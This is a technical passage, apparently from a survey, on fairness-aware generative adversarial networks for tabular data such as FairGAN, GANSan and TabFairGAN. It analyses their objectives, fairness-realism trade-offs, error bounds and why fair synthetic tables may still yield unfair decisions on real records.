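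The fairness term can also come from a fixed classifier. *FairFinGAN* (Le Quy, Nguyen Tuan and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on real data, freezes it, and penalises the generator for any difference between the classifier's average predictions for the two groups in the generated data. The penalty does not cover the generated labels. On Adult, with race as the sensitive attribute, the parity version reversed the gap in the data from 0.10 to −0.65, and a logistic regression fitted to the generated table had a gap of −0.62. The equalized odds version left a gap of 0.004 in the data.

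All these designs treat every link between S and their target as unwanted. *Achieving Causal Fairness through Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) bases its generator on causal definitions of fairness instead.

### Rewriting real records

GANSan modifies real people's records instead of inventing new ones, so it can help an applicant who wants to hide their sex or race from an employer. Its sanitizer is a network that takes a person's whole record plus some random numbers and returns a modified record without the sensitive attribute S. Applicants could run it on their own devices before sending anything.

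A discriminator tries to recover S from the modified record, and the sanitizer minimises

$$\alpha\left(\tfrac12-\mathrm{BER}\right)+(1-\alpha)\cdot(\text{distance from the original record}),$$

where BER is the discriminator's balanced error rate and α plays the part of the fairness weight. No network checks realism. The second term is supposed to keep each record plausible by keeping it near its source.

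The first attempts failed because the sanitizer, trained with an ordinary average error over all columns, returned the same profile for everyone. This hides S perfectly, and a profile in the middle of the data is not very far from most people. Aïvodji and colleagues solved the problem by giving each column its own loss and updating the network for each loss in turn. They also began to measure diversity, the average distance between pairs of records, because closeness to the originals does not reliably reveal a collapse. Even with α = 1, when the original record no longer counts, their fidelity score was about 0.88 out of 1.

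The tests used 45,222 rows of Adult and three kinds of classifier that had played no part in training. At α = 0.9875, their balanced error rate for guessing sex rose from 0.14–0.18 to 0.47–0.48. Fidelity was 0.94, and diversity fell by about 15%.

Such averages hide drastic changes to some records. The most heavily altered record in one run described a divorced, 42-year-old Black state employee from Jamaica with a doctorate. The sanitized version described a white husband from Peru, almost 50, with a bachelor's degree and a clerical job in the federal government. The value "Husband" no longer reveals sex once it can also appear in women's records, but the loss of the doctorate would matter to an employer.

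Classification results depend on which records the sanitizer has changed. These figures are for gradient boosting, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, again at α = 0.9875.

| Training records | Test records | Accuracy | Classifier gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 86.3% | 0.171 |
| Rewritten | Rewritten | 96.5% | 0.045 |
| Rewritten features, original labels | Rewritten features, original labels | 91.2% | 0.053 |
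| Rewritten | Original | 72.4% | 0.111 |
| Original | Rewritten features, original labels | 83.1% | 0.035 |

The rewritten features predict the original labels better than the original features do, which is suspicious because the sanitizer in these experiments also received the label, Y, and could encode it in the features. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest that accuracy improves because the sanitizer makes profiles more coherent with their decisions and because less diverse data is easier to classify. Y would not be available for a new job applicant, since no decision has been made yet. The journal version, *Local Data Debiasing for Fairness Based on Generative Adversarial Training* (2021), points out that the sanitizer can work without Y, but the reported accuracies come from a sanitizer that uses it.

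The fourth row corresponds to FairGAN's intended use, in which a classifier is trained on altered records and then applied to unaltered ones. GANSan does badly here, with accuracy below the 75% that comes from predicting a low income for everyone in this data, whereas Aïvodji and colleagues quote 82% for FairGAN, with a gap of 0.05. GANSan works well in the last row, which is the applicant's case, where an existing classifier receives a rewritten record. In the journal version, a slightly higher α of 0.9938 reduced the gap to 0.011 with 82.4% accuracy.

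When use of the sanitizer is voluntary, the choice to use it can also reveal a person's group. The journal version examined mixtures of original and rewritten records and found that a classifier could easily tell the two apart when everyone in one group used the sanitizer and nobody in the other did.

### Categories and labels

Each design must produce categories in a way that lets the discriminators' corrections reach the generator. In FairGAN, Xu and colleagues represent each person in Adult as a vector of 57 zeros and ones, few enough that columns such as age must have been reduced to broad ranges. An autoencoder first learns to reproduce these vectors by minimising squared error. The main training keeps only its decoder, which corrections from both discriminators adjust along with the rest of the generator. The decoder may stop matching its original encoder, but this does no harm because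 the encoder is no longer used.

FairFinGAN produces categories directly with a Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to each category's score and converts the scores into fractions that sum to 1. At a low "temperature" setting, here 0.2, one fraction is usually close to 1 and the others close to 0, so a generated row looks much like a real one, but its values can still change by small amounts. Fairness GAN has only one discrete output, the label, and treats it as continuous. During training, the label values range from −0.8 to 0.8 with a little added noise, which helps keep training stable.

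Numerical columns can also cause trouble. In the Adult dataset, 91% of people have no capital gains and 95% have no capital losses. Aïvodji and colleagues found that unless they took logarithms first, their sanitizer set both columns to zero for everyone and the method did not converge.

### Training order, balance and collapse

The easiest way to satisfy the fairness term alone is to produce output that doesn't depend on S or anything else, as GANSan's identical profiles illustrate. Only the realism or distance term opposes this. This is probably one reason FairGAN delays its second contest until the generator already produces varied records. *TabFairGAN* (Rajabi and Garibay, 2021) also adds its fairness term only in a second phase. FairFinGAN trains for 150 passes without the term and 50 with it, and halves the generator's learning rate for the second phase to make each correction smaller.

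The designs differ far more in how often they update each network. FairGAN updates its generator twice for every update of a discriminator. FairFinGAN updates its critic, which serves as a realism discriminator, four times per generator update. GANSan trains its discriminator on 50 batches of 100 records for each batch that trains the sanitizer. A discriminator that lags behind the generator underestimates the remaining dependence, and FairGAN's ratio carries the most risk of this. None of the experiments varied the ratio by itself, so its effect is unknown.

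FairGAN's data gap varied widely across five generated tables, averaging 0.041 with a standard deviation of 0.030, more than ten times the deviation for an ordinary adversarial network. The balanced error rate for guessing sex from the features was much steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.004. The data gap may vary more partly because the label is a single column. With Adult's proportions of high and low earners, a data gap of 0.04 adds only about 0.001 to the mutual information if the label is considered alone, and D₂ can easily miss such a small signal. FairGAN+ avoids the problem by drawing the label independently of S.

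Small datasets make training less stable. On German Credit, which has 1,000 loan applicants, Aïvodji and colleagues found that the diversity of GANSan's output varied widely at some settings, and that most profiles became identical at α = 1. Protection was also weaker against some classifiers than others. At one of the strongest settings, the balanced error rate for predicting applicants' age group was 0.45 with gradient boosting but 0.32 with a support vector machine.

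### Sensitive attributes with more than two values

FairGAN assumes a single binary attribute. Extending it to k groups is simple in principle. D₂ returns one probability per group, training draws an equal-sized batch from each group, and independence corresponds to an output of 1/k for every group. Small groups are a problem mainly for D₁, which has few examples to learn from if the real table contains only a few dozen records from such a group.

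In practice, researchers usually merge the groups. For the celebrity photographs, *Fairness GAN* reduces a six-point scale of skin types to light and dark. Aïvodji and colleagues divide German Credit's applicants at age 25, where earlier research had found the measured discrimination to be greatest. Le Quy and colleagues put people from 25 to 65 in one group and everyone younger or older in the other. Independence from the merged attribute does not rule out differences inside each group. A table that doesn't reveal whether someone is over 25 may still distinguish people of 30 from people of 60, and one that groups people under 25 with those over 65 may still reveal which of the two a person is.

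Continuous attributes need a different adversary, and Fairness GAN leaves them to future work. A network trained to predict age using squared error can at best learn the average age for a given record, so it detects only differences in averages. Suppose everyone in one occupation is 45, while another occupation contains equal numbers of people aged 25 and 65. The average is 45 in both, so the adversary misses the information that occupation carries about age. Full independence requires an adversary that predicts the whole distribution of ages.

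Separate adversaries for sex and race can also miss information about the two combined. In a table with equal numbers of white women, white men, Black women and Black men, a column might be 1 for white women and Black men and 0 for everyone else. Both adversaries would do no better than chance from this column, even though it narrows each person to two of the four groups. A single adversary that predicts the combination would detect this, but the number of groups grows quickly as attributes are added. Two sexes and Adult's five racial categories make ten groups, some of them very small.

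Some generators do address several attributes at once. *Constructing a Fair Classifier with Generated Fair Data* describes one that creates samples across the groups defined by multiple sensitive attributes. In *Fair and Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Data Generation*, Adouani and Dagdia (2025) add a "Fairness Critic" that penalises correlations between the synthetic data and sensitive attributes. If the critic measures correlation with each attribute separately, it would miss the column in the example above, which is correlated with neither sex nor race alone.

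## The cost in realism and accuracy

A perfect copy of the real records keeps their dependence on S, so realism and independence conflict. Total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event, sets a minimum on how much realism full independence must cost. It runs from 0 to 1. Write q₁ and q₀ for the real distributions of men's and women's records, and suppose that a generator gives both groups the same distribution p. By the triangle inequality,

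$$\mathrm{TV}(q_1,p)+\mathrm{TV}(q_0,p)\;\ge\;\mathrm{TV}(q_1,q_0).$$

The right side of the inequality depends only on the real data. In Adult it is at least 0.69, the gap of the linear support vector machine that guesses sex from the other columns. A generated table whose other columns are fully independent of sex must therefore be at a distance of about 0.35 or more from the real records for at least one sex. Whatever method produced the table, some property must be at least about 35 percentage points more or less common among that sex's generated records than among its real ones.

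### A trade-off in one column

The earlier example of a single column shows how FairGAN's objective divides the loss. Again 80% of real men and 20% of real women work long hours (x = 1), and the groups are equal in size. By symmetry, the best generator sets x = 1 for a share a of artificial men and 1 − a of artificial women. Write h(a) = −a log a − (1−a) log(1−a) for the entropy of a yes-or-no column. Leaving out constants and a factor of two, the generator minimises

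$$F(a)=\Big[h\big(\tfrac{0.8+a}{2}\big)-\tfrac12h(0.8)-\tfrac12h(a)\Big]+\lambda\,\big[\log 2-h(a)\big].$$

The first bracket is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the real and the generated table, and the second is the divergence between the two generated groups. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\log\frac{a}{1-a}=\frac{1}{1+2\lambda}\,\log\frac{0.8+a}{1.2-a}.$$

At λ = 0 the solution is a = 0.8, a perfect copy. For other values a few rounds of substitution are enough.

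| λ | P(x=1) for men and women | Gap | Divergence from real data | Divergence between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 and 0.200 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.193 |
| 0.5 | 0.606 and 0.394 | 0.21 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 0.563 and 0.437 | 0.126 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.535 and 0.465 | 0.070 | 0.040 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.508 and 0.492 | 0.015 | 0.048 | 0.0001 |
| no limit | 0.500 and 0.500 | 0 | 0.051 | 0 |

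The first reductions in dependence sacrifice relatively little realism. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 removes almost 90% of the dependence and loses less than half as much realism as full independence does. This is because a perfect copy minimizes the first bracket, so small changes to the copy barely raise that bracket, while the second bracket falls steeply.

Near equality, however, a small gap reduces the divergence from the real data more than it raises the fairness penalty, so no finite λ closes the gap completely. Suppose the generator has reached 0.5 for both groups and opens a small gap d, with men slightly above women. The penalty rises by about λd²/2, while the divergence falls by about 0.155d. With λ = 10 and d = 0.01, the penalty rises by 0.0005 and the divergence falls by about 0.0015, so the gap lowers the total loss. The loss is lowest near d = 0.155/λ. Reducing the gap to 0.01 therefore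 requires a λ of about 15, and reducing it to 0.001 requires about 155.

The same argument applies to whole records. When two distributions are nearly equal, the divergence between them grows with the square of their difference. Moving each group's generated distribution a little toward its real one improves realism in proportion to the size of the move, so for a small enough move, realism improves by more than the divergence grows.

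Unlike FairGAN's Jensen-Shannon penalty, a penalty proportional to the parity gap itself can produce exact parity once its weight λ is large enough. In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that minimise their error rate plus λ times the parity gap. They prove that λ never has to exceed the larger group's share of the population, about 0.67 in Adult, to reach exact parity. In the one-column example, replacing the second divergence with the plain gap would give exact equality at any λ above 0.155.

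### The distribution both groups approach

As λ grows without limit, the generator gives both groups one shared distribution, p, and the realism term alone decides which. With groups of equal size, it minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{JSD}(q_1\,\|\,p)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{JSD}(q_0\,\|\,p).$$

Adding a little probability to one record r changes the first divergence at the rate ½ log[2p(r)/(q₁(r)+p(r))], and the second at the same rate with q₀ in place of q₁. The probabilities must still sum to 1, so any addition has to come from another record. At the minimum no such transfer can help, which means that the two rates add up to the same constant at every record. Removing the logarithms gives

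$$4\,p(r)^2=c\,\big(q_1(r)+p(r)\big)\big(q_0(r)+p(r)\big),$$

where c is whatever number makes p sum to 1. *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2019) calls this kind of average a Jensen-Shannon centroid and shows that it is unique.

The equation is easy to solve when the two groups have no records in common. Where only men's records occur, q₀(r) = 0 and the equation reduces to p(r) = q₁(r)·c/(4−c). Where only women's records occur, it reduces to the same expression with q₀ in place of q₁. The probabilities must sum to 1, so 2c/(4−c) = 1 and c = 4/3. The solution is therefore p = ½q₀ + ½q₁, an equal mixture of the two real distributions.

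The centroid gives more weight than the plain mixture to values the groups share. Suppose half the men are in an all-male occupation, half the women are in an all-female one, and everyone else is in a third. The plain mixture would put 25%, 25% and 50% of people in these occupations, while the centroid would put about 21%, 21% and 59%.

When the groups differ in size, the shared distribution is closer to the majority's, because the realism discriminator is trained on more of the majority's records. If men and women in the Adult dataset had no records in common, about 77% of the rows in the shared distribution would look like men's records, although men make up 67% of the table.

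In the FairGAN paper's toy experiment, where the two groups are centred on 1 and 3, the shared distribution at large λ therefore has two peaks. Xu and colleagues instead obtained a single near-normal peak in the middle, where real records are rare, and a good realism discriminator would detect records placed there. The optimum at λ = 1 also has two peaks. For groups with no overlap, it draws 62% of each artificial group from that group's real distribution and 38% from the other's. If the stated spread of 0.5 is a variance and not a standard deviation, the two peaks at large λ merge into a broad plateau between 1 and 3.

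The midpoint is the right answer when it matters how far each value has to move. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) discusses moving both groups' records to a Wasserstein barycentre, an average that takes this distance into account. For normal distributions centred on 1 and 3 with equal spread, the barycentre is a normal distribution centred on 2. The Jensen-Shannon divergence does not depend on the distance between values, so 2 and 200 count the same if neither occurs in the real data. Transport also allows records to be moved only part of the way to the barycentre. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (Xu and Strohmer, 2022) shows that the path from the groups' distributions of predicted outcomes to their barycentre gives the best available trade-off between squared prediction error and the distance between groups.

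The best choice among these shared distributions depends on the column. A 40-hour week is a sensible compromise between 30 and 50 hours, but occupations such as nursing and carpentry have no midpoint.

### FairGAN's measured losses on Adult

Xu and colleagues measured realism by the Euclidean distance between the probabilities of each possible record, sex included, in the real and artificial tables. The distance was 0.0198 for an ordinary adversarial network and 0.0208 for FairGAN at λ = 1. Filling in the sex column at random, which removes all dependence on it, gave 0.0227. FairGAN's increase of 0.0010, though small in absolute terms, is therefore about a third of the 0.0029 increase from random filling.

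A Euclidean distance between such long lists of probabilities depends mostly on the most common records, because it squares each difference. Two tables of 48,842 rows with no repeats and no row in common would be only 0.0064 apart, closer than any table in the experiment was to the real one. A value of 0.02 is therefore little evidence of whether the less common rows are believable.

The paper also lists separate distances for men (0.0111) and women (0.0176), labelled as distances within each sex. Their squares add up to the square of 0.0208, and the same pattern holds for all four networks compared. This would happen if each distance were measured on that sex's portion of the joint table. In that case, dividing by each group's share gives distances within each sex of about 0.017 for men and 0.053 for women. The imbalance is nearly the same in the ordinary network, so it probably comes from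 the smaller number of women rather than the fairness term.

Accuracy on real records is easier to interpret. Xu and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on each type of table with the sex column removed, then tested them on real people's records.

| Classifier | Trained on real data | Trained on an ordinary network's tables | Trained on FairGAN's tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 0.8469 | 0.8363 | 0.8217 |
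| Support vector machine with a radial kernel | 0.8433 | 0.8342 | 0.8178 |
| Decision tree | 0.8240 | 0.8190 | 0.8044 |

Training on FairGAN's tables lowered the linear classifier's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. About 1.1 points of that loss came from using artificial data of any kind, which leaves about 1.5 for fairness. The classifier's parity gap on real people fell by a much larger proportion than its accuracy. But a rule that predicts a low income for everyone is already right for 76% of the people in Adult. The classifier trained on real data beat that rule by only 8.6 points, and training on FairGAN's tables removed nearly 30% of that advantage.

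These estimates are rough. Across five generated tables, the linear classifier's accuracy had a standard deviation of about one percentage point, not much smaller than the loss of accuracy from the fairness constraint. The ordinary network also trained for only 2,000 passes through the data, half as many as FairGAN, whose extra training may have offset some of the loss. *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (2026) found that results varied as much between random seeds as they did from the fairness effects, so it paired each run with one that used the same seed and differed only in having no fairness mechanism.

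Xu and colleagues also varied λ from 0 to 2. As λ increased, the data gap and the gap of a linear classifier tested on real people both fell sharply, while the distance from the real table rose slightly and accuracy fell slightly. They conclude that utility stays steady while discrimination falls. The one-column example predicts a less flat curve, with about 65% of the eventual loss of realism already present at λ = 1. However, Xu and colleagues report standard deviations of up to 0.001 for the distance and one percentage point for accuracy. These are about as large as the changes at issue, so their curves could hardly have revealed such a pattern. In the newer generators that *TABFAIRGDT* (2025) compares, raising the fairness weight often reduced utility.

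### What column-by-column checks miss

Besides measuring distances, Xu and colleagues plot the real table against the artificial one, one column at a time, and FairGAN's points lie close to the diagonal that marks a perfect match. These plots don't show whether the generator has preserved the relationships between columns. *How Well Does Your Tabular Generator Learn the Structure of Tabular Data?* (2025) points out that a generator can do very well on this kind of check by drawing each column independently of all the others.

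If each column of a table is generated separately, the table is perfectly fair, because sex is independent of every other column. It would also pass a test of realism that checks one column at a time. But it would be useless for predicting the label, which would have no connection with education, occupation or hours worked.

*Measuring the Dependency Gap* (Zhang, 2026) tested how well the usual scores detect artificial tables in which every link between columns has been destroyed. One common score trains a logistic regression to tell real rows from artificial ones, and reaches 1 when the regression does no better than chance. Scrambled rows from the Adult dataset scored 0.998. A score based on pairs of columns did somewhat better, giving such tables 0.69 to 0.79 across datasets. Gradient-boosted trees, which can use combinations of columns, separated them from real rows almost perfectly.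 Classifiers trained on the scrambled rows lost between 0.38 and 0.61 in F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well they find members of the rarer class.

FairGAN's rows are clearly not scrambled, since a classifier trained on scrambled rows could not be right about 82% of real people. Partial scrambling is harder to rule out. The easiest way for a generator to hide sex may be to weaken the links between columns that jointly reveal it, such as occupation and hours, while leaving each column's totals unchanged. Plots of individual columns would not show this, and a test based on predicting income would show it only where the weakened links matter for income. The same table can also score well on one measure and badly on another. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026) reports the lowest error in pairwise correlations of all the methods it compares, but its error in column densities is 0.194, against 0.015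 for a generator with no fairness term.

### A lower bound on classification error

The measurements on Adult concern particular networks. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a limit that holds for every classifier with statistical parity. Let b₁ and b₀ be the real shares of men and women with the favourable label, known as base rates, and let e₁ and e₀ be the classifier's error rates in the two groups. Then

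$$e_1+e_0\;\ge\;|b_1-b_0|.$$

The proof bounds the error rate for each group. If the classifier gives the favourable outcome to a share t of the men, its predictions must be wrong for at least a share |b₁ − t| of them. Parity means that t is the same for women, so their error rate is at least |b₀ − t|. The distances from t to b₁ and b₀ add up to at least |b₁ − b₀|, so the two error rates do too.

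In the version of Adult that Zhao and Gordon used, the two groups' base rates are 0.310 and 0.113, so their error rates must add up to at least 0.197, and one must be at least 0.0985. If parity holds only approximately, the bound on the sum falls by the remaining gap between the groups' positive prediction rates.

This is a weaker constraint on Adult than it may appear, because the bound weights both groups' error rates equally, while overall accuracy weights them by group size. A classifier that knew everyone's income could reach parity by giving the favourable prediction to an extra 19.7% of women, and it would be wrong about only 6.4% of the whole population. Denying the prediction to 19.7% of men instead would make it wrong about 13.3%. Real classifiers on Adult are much further from perfect. The network that Zhao and Gordon trained with no fairness term had group error rates adding up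 to 0.275, already above the bound. So the theorem rules out a perfect classifier with parity, but it doesn't force an ordinary one to lose any accuracy.

One experiment shows how much a type of adversary reduces a classifier's accuracy. The classifier was trained on real data against an adversary trained to predict sex from the classifier's last hidden layer, and the adversary's weight was raised in steps.

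| Weight of the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Classifier gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Raising the weight to 5 removed most of the classifier's gap and reduced its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Raising it from 5 to 50 reduced accuracy by another 3.5 points but barely changed the gap. Over the whole range, error rates calculated from the sums and differences that Zhao and Gordon report rose from about 0.20 to 0.24 for men and from about 0.08 to 0.12 for women.

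Sharma and colleagues help explain why early reductions in unfairness lower accuracy so little. They start from the known result that the most accurate classifier with parity predicts each person's probability of a favourable label and then applies a separate threshold to each group, higher than ½ for the advantaged group and lower for the other. Predictions change first for people whose probability is close to ½, for whom either answer is almost equally likely to be right. Later changes affect people whose labels are easier to predict, so each one lowers accuracy more. On the Adult dataset, the estimated best trade-off between error and unfairness had lower error than three established fairness methods at the same level of unfairness, so some of the accuracy that such methods lose is due to the methods rather than to parity.

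However, FairGAN should not be judged against that curve. The thresholds require each person's sex as an input at decision time, whereas a classifier trained on FairGAN's tables without the sex column must apply the same rule to everyone.

### Accuracy measured against biased labels

All of these accuracy losses are measured against the recorded labels. If past discrimination shaped the labels, some of the predictions counted as errors actually correct for that discrimination. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) gives the example of redlining in the United States, where lenders refused loans to qualified Black applicants. A classifier that approved such applicants would appear less accurate when tested against the lenders' records. *How to be fair?* (2024) calls the trade-off between fairness and accuracy false, because researchers measure both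 on data that they assume to be biased.

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) give this objection a theoretical basis in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* They prove that for any fair classifier that is less accurate than it could be on the observed data, there is an ideal distribution on which the same classifier is both fair and as accurate as possible. The proof concerns equal opportunity, not the statistical parity that FairGAN aims for. It also shows only that such a distribution exists, not that it resembles the world as it would be without discrimination. The theorem would hold even for data with no history of bias.

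Testing the objection requires two sets of labels for the same people, and few datasets have both. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) used records of 856 school students that included both their actual results and human judges' predictions of those results. It trained classifiers on the judges' predictions. Fairer classifiers were less accurate, as usual, when measured against further predictions by the judges, but more accurate when measured against the students' actual results. The methods that did best on the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy did worse on the actual results. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) found a milder version of this effect in simulated data, where a fair decision rule scored worse than an unfair one against the biased labels but had similar true utility.

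The objection is sound where the label is somebody's judgement of a person. Zhao and Gordon's bound then applies to the wrong base rates, and it would be zero if the true ones were equal. But data from 856 students and a simulation are little evidence of how large the correction usually is.

This argument is weaker for Adult, where the label records what people earned. Defrance and colleagues hold that the census tasks in their own benchmark, one of which also concerns income, have no label bias, though they have other biases. Women's lower pay may well reflect discrimination, but the records of that pay are still accurate. If the purpose is to predict income, the 2.5 points that the linear classifier lost with FairGAN's tables are a real loss. If a bank or an employer uses income as a stand-in for reliability or skill, some of those points may not be a loss, but Adult has no column that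 could be used to measure how many.

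## Why independent records need not produce fair decisions on real people

A classifier trained on FairGAN's tables makes decisions about real people, whose records never pass through the generator. In the FairGAN paper, Xu and colleagues briefly argue that the classifier will achieve statistical parity on real records once the generated features are uncorrelated with sex. They treat an artificial person's sex and a real person's sex as the same variable because the generator receives s as an input. But the generator changes only its own records, so real features still predict sex as well as before.

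### A fair table and an unfair rule

The paper's toy data provides a counterexample. Real x has a mean of 1 for the group s = 1 and 3 for the group s = 0, and we can assume a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. Suppose a generator centres x on 2 for both groups, keeps the same standard deviation, and sets y = 1 whenever x is below 2. Half of each artificial group then has the favourable label, so the data gap is zero. No rule can guess s from x and y better than chance, so the best attribute discriminator outputs ½ for every record.

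A classifier trained on this table learns to accept anyone with x below 2. That threshold is two standard deviations above the mean of one real group and two below the mean of the other. Writing Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the acceptance rates for real people are

$$P(x<2\mid s=1)=\Phi(2)\approx 97.7\%,\qquad P(x<2\mid s=0)=\Phi(-2)\approx 2.3\%.$$

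The classifier gap is 0.954 on real people and zero on generated records. A two-peaked shared distribution, like the one that minimises FairGAN's objective at large λ, would lead to the same rule. If the real labels also followed the rule "x below 2", a classifier trained on the real data would have learned it too, and training on the fair table instead would have made no difference.

Adding a second feature, x₂, to the first, x₁, shows what the gap depends on. x₂ is independent of x₁ and has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 in both groups, in both the real data and the generated table. The generator now sets y = 1 when a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂ is below 2, where a is the weight on the proxy, x₁.

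| Weight on the proxy, a | Accepted in each generated group | Accepted in real group s = 1 | Accepted in real group s = 0 | Real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 92.1% | 7.9% | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 68.6% | 31.4% | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 58.7% | 41.3% | 0.17 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

All five generated tables are completely independent of s, yet the real gap ranges from 0 to 0.95. A classifier learns how the label depends on the features, and independence does not limit how much the label can depend on a proxy.

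*Synthetic Data* (2022) notes that a predictor trained on private synthetic data is also private, but a predictor trained on fair synthetic data may become unfair on real data because the features have a different distribution there.

### When parity carries over

The classifier's decisions keep parity on real people if their records first go through the same transformation as the training records. In the toy example, adding 1 to x for people with s = 1 and subtracting 1 for people with s = 0 centres both real groups on 2, and the rule then accepts half of each. Feldman and colleagues' repair method does this for any numerical column, replacing each value with the value at the same rank in a distribution between those of the groups. To apply such a transformation, the decision-maker needs to know every applicant's sex. GANSan also rewrites real people's records, but FairGAN can't, because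 its generator doesn't take an existing record as input.

Experiments sometimes overlook the need to repair the test records too. Rajabi and Garibay used Feldman and colleagues' repair as the baseline for their generator, TabFairGAN. They trained decision trees on repaired records and tested them on unrepaired ones. On a dataset of law students, the trees had a gap of 0.289, only slightly below the 0.302 in the original labels. This result is weak evidence of how the repair performs when it is also applied to the test records.

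Parity also carries over if the classifier has learned to ignore the proxies. *DECAF* (2021), which presents a causal method for generating fair tables, defines a synthetic distribution as fair if the best predictor trained on it meets the chosen criterion on the distribution where people will use that predictor, normally the real one. For statistical parity, the paper requires the columns that carry all the table's information about the label to be independent of S in the real data.

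Decisions can be fair even when the generated table reveals S. In the last row of the example above, the generator could have left x₁ at its real values, making s easy to guess, and the classifier would still have treated the two real groups alike. Independence is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for fair decisions.

Ignoring every proxy can make a classifier much worse at predicting the label. *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* reports results for generators that cut every causal path from S to the label. On Adult, classifiers trained on tables from its causal diffusion models had an average gap of 0.025 on real people. Their average AUC, the probability of ranking a random high earner above a random low earner, was 0.493, no better than guessing. Without the cuts, the average AUC was 0.805. Most of the columns that help to predict income in Adult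 also vary with sex.

A third route is to keep the generated features realistic within each group. Let q₁, q₀, p₁ and p₀ now stand for the real and generated distributions of the features alone. Accepting a person is an event, so the acceptance rate for a group can differ between real and generated records by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. For any classifier that uses only the features,

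$$|\text{real gap}|\;\le\;|\text{generated gap}|+\mathrm{TV}(q_1,p_1)+\mathrm{TV}(q_0,p_0).$$

If the generated features match the real ones within each group, both distances are zero and the gap is the same on real records as on generated ones. Full independence makes such a match impossible whenever the real groups differ. In Adult, the two distances must then add up to at least 0.69, far above the gap of 0.18 that a linear classifier has without any fairness measure.

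### FairGAN's classifiers on real records

Despite this, FairGAN's tables reduced the gap on real people in the original experiment. Xu and colleagues measured both accuracy and the gap on real records for each of their three kinds of classifier. The figures after ± are standard deviations across five generated tables.

| Training data | Data gap | Linear support vector machine | Support vector machine with a radial kernel | Decision tree |
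|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.1989 | 0.1784 | 0.1788 | 0.1547 |
| Ordinary adversarial network | 0.1798 | 0.1712 ± 0.0062 | 0.1623 ± 0.0050 | 0.1640 ± 0.0077 |
| NaïveFairGAN-I | 0.0025 | 0.1580 ± 0.0076 | 0.1602 ± 0.0053 | 0.1506 ± 0.0070 |
| NaïveFairGAN-II | 0.0062 | 0.1579 ± 0.0079 | 0.1603 ± 0.0087 | 0.1588 ± 0.0264 |
| FairGAN | 0.0411 | 0.0461 ± 0.0424 | 0.0526 ± 0.0353 | 0.0754 ± 0.0641 |

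The linear classifier's gap fell by about three quarters and the decision tree's by about half. The gaps barely fell with the naïve networks' tables, despite almost perfect parity in the labels.

The theorem about FairGAN's objective cannot explain this difference, because it applies only to generated records. The naïve tables also come closer to independence than FairGAN's do. Their features and labels are almost unrelated to the sex column, but a linear classifier could guess sex from FairGAN's features with a balanced error rate of 0.386. That error rate implies that the classifier's guesses would have a parity gap of about 0.23 even on FairGAN's own records. The income classifiers had much smaller gaps, so they must have relied on the traces of sex far less than they could have.

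FairGAN cannot simply shuffle the sex column, and it probably helped by weakening the link between the proxies and the label. If being a husband becomes less closely tied to a high income, a classifier learns to give that value less weight, as in the lower rows of the two-feature example. The objective does not directly require this, and the experiment did not measure how much each classifier relied on each column.

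The results also varied widely from table to table. For the decision tree, the standard deviation of 0.0641 is almost as large as the mean. With only five tables, a conventional 95% interval for the mean gap runs from about zero to 0.155, the gap of the tree trained on real data. Because the gaps are signed, tables that favour women could partly cancel those that favour men in the average. An organisation that publishes one table gets that table's gap, which could be far from the average.

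Later tests of FairGAN on Adult gave mixed results. In *DECAF*, neural networks trained on FairGAN's tables had an average gap of 0.097 on real records, compared with 0.180 for networks trained on real data. Abroshan, Elliott and Khalili (2024), in *Imposing Fairness Constraints in Synthetic Data Generation*, ran a similar test ten times. With logistic regression, the average gap was 0.029. With a neural network, it was 0.157 (standard deviation 0.244), compared with 0.185 after training on real data. For absolute gaps, a standard deviation that large means at least one of the ten runs had a gap of about 0.5 or more.

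Even the figure of 0.029 is weak evidence of fairness, because a classifier that accepts very few people can hardly have a large difference in acceptance rates. The precision and recall that Abroshan and colleagues report make sense only if low income is the positive class, and they imply that the logistic regression labelled just 2% or 3% of people as high earners. On these averages, one sex's acceptance rate must have been less than half the other's. The American 80% rule, which *Beyond Privacy* (2023) describes as one possible threshold for fairness, treats any ratio below 0.8 as a sign of disparate impact.

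This kind of collapse does not explain the original result. The linear classifier that Xu and colleagues trained on FairGAN's tables was six percentage points more accurate than a rule that predicts a low income for everyone, so it must have accepted at least 6% of people. But they do not report the acceptance rates needed to convert their gaps into ratios.

### Equal labels in TabFairGAN's tables

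TabFairGAN penalises only the parity gap in the generated labels and has no attribute discriminator. Rajabi and Garibay trained it five times on each of four datasets, fitted decision trees to the generated tables and tested the trees on real records.

| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Gap in the real labels | Gap in the generated labels | Classifier gap on real records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | 0.195 | 0.009 ± 0.027 | 0.082 ± 0.038 |
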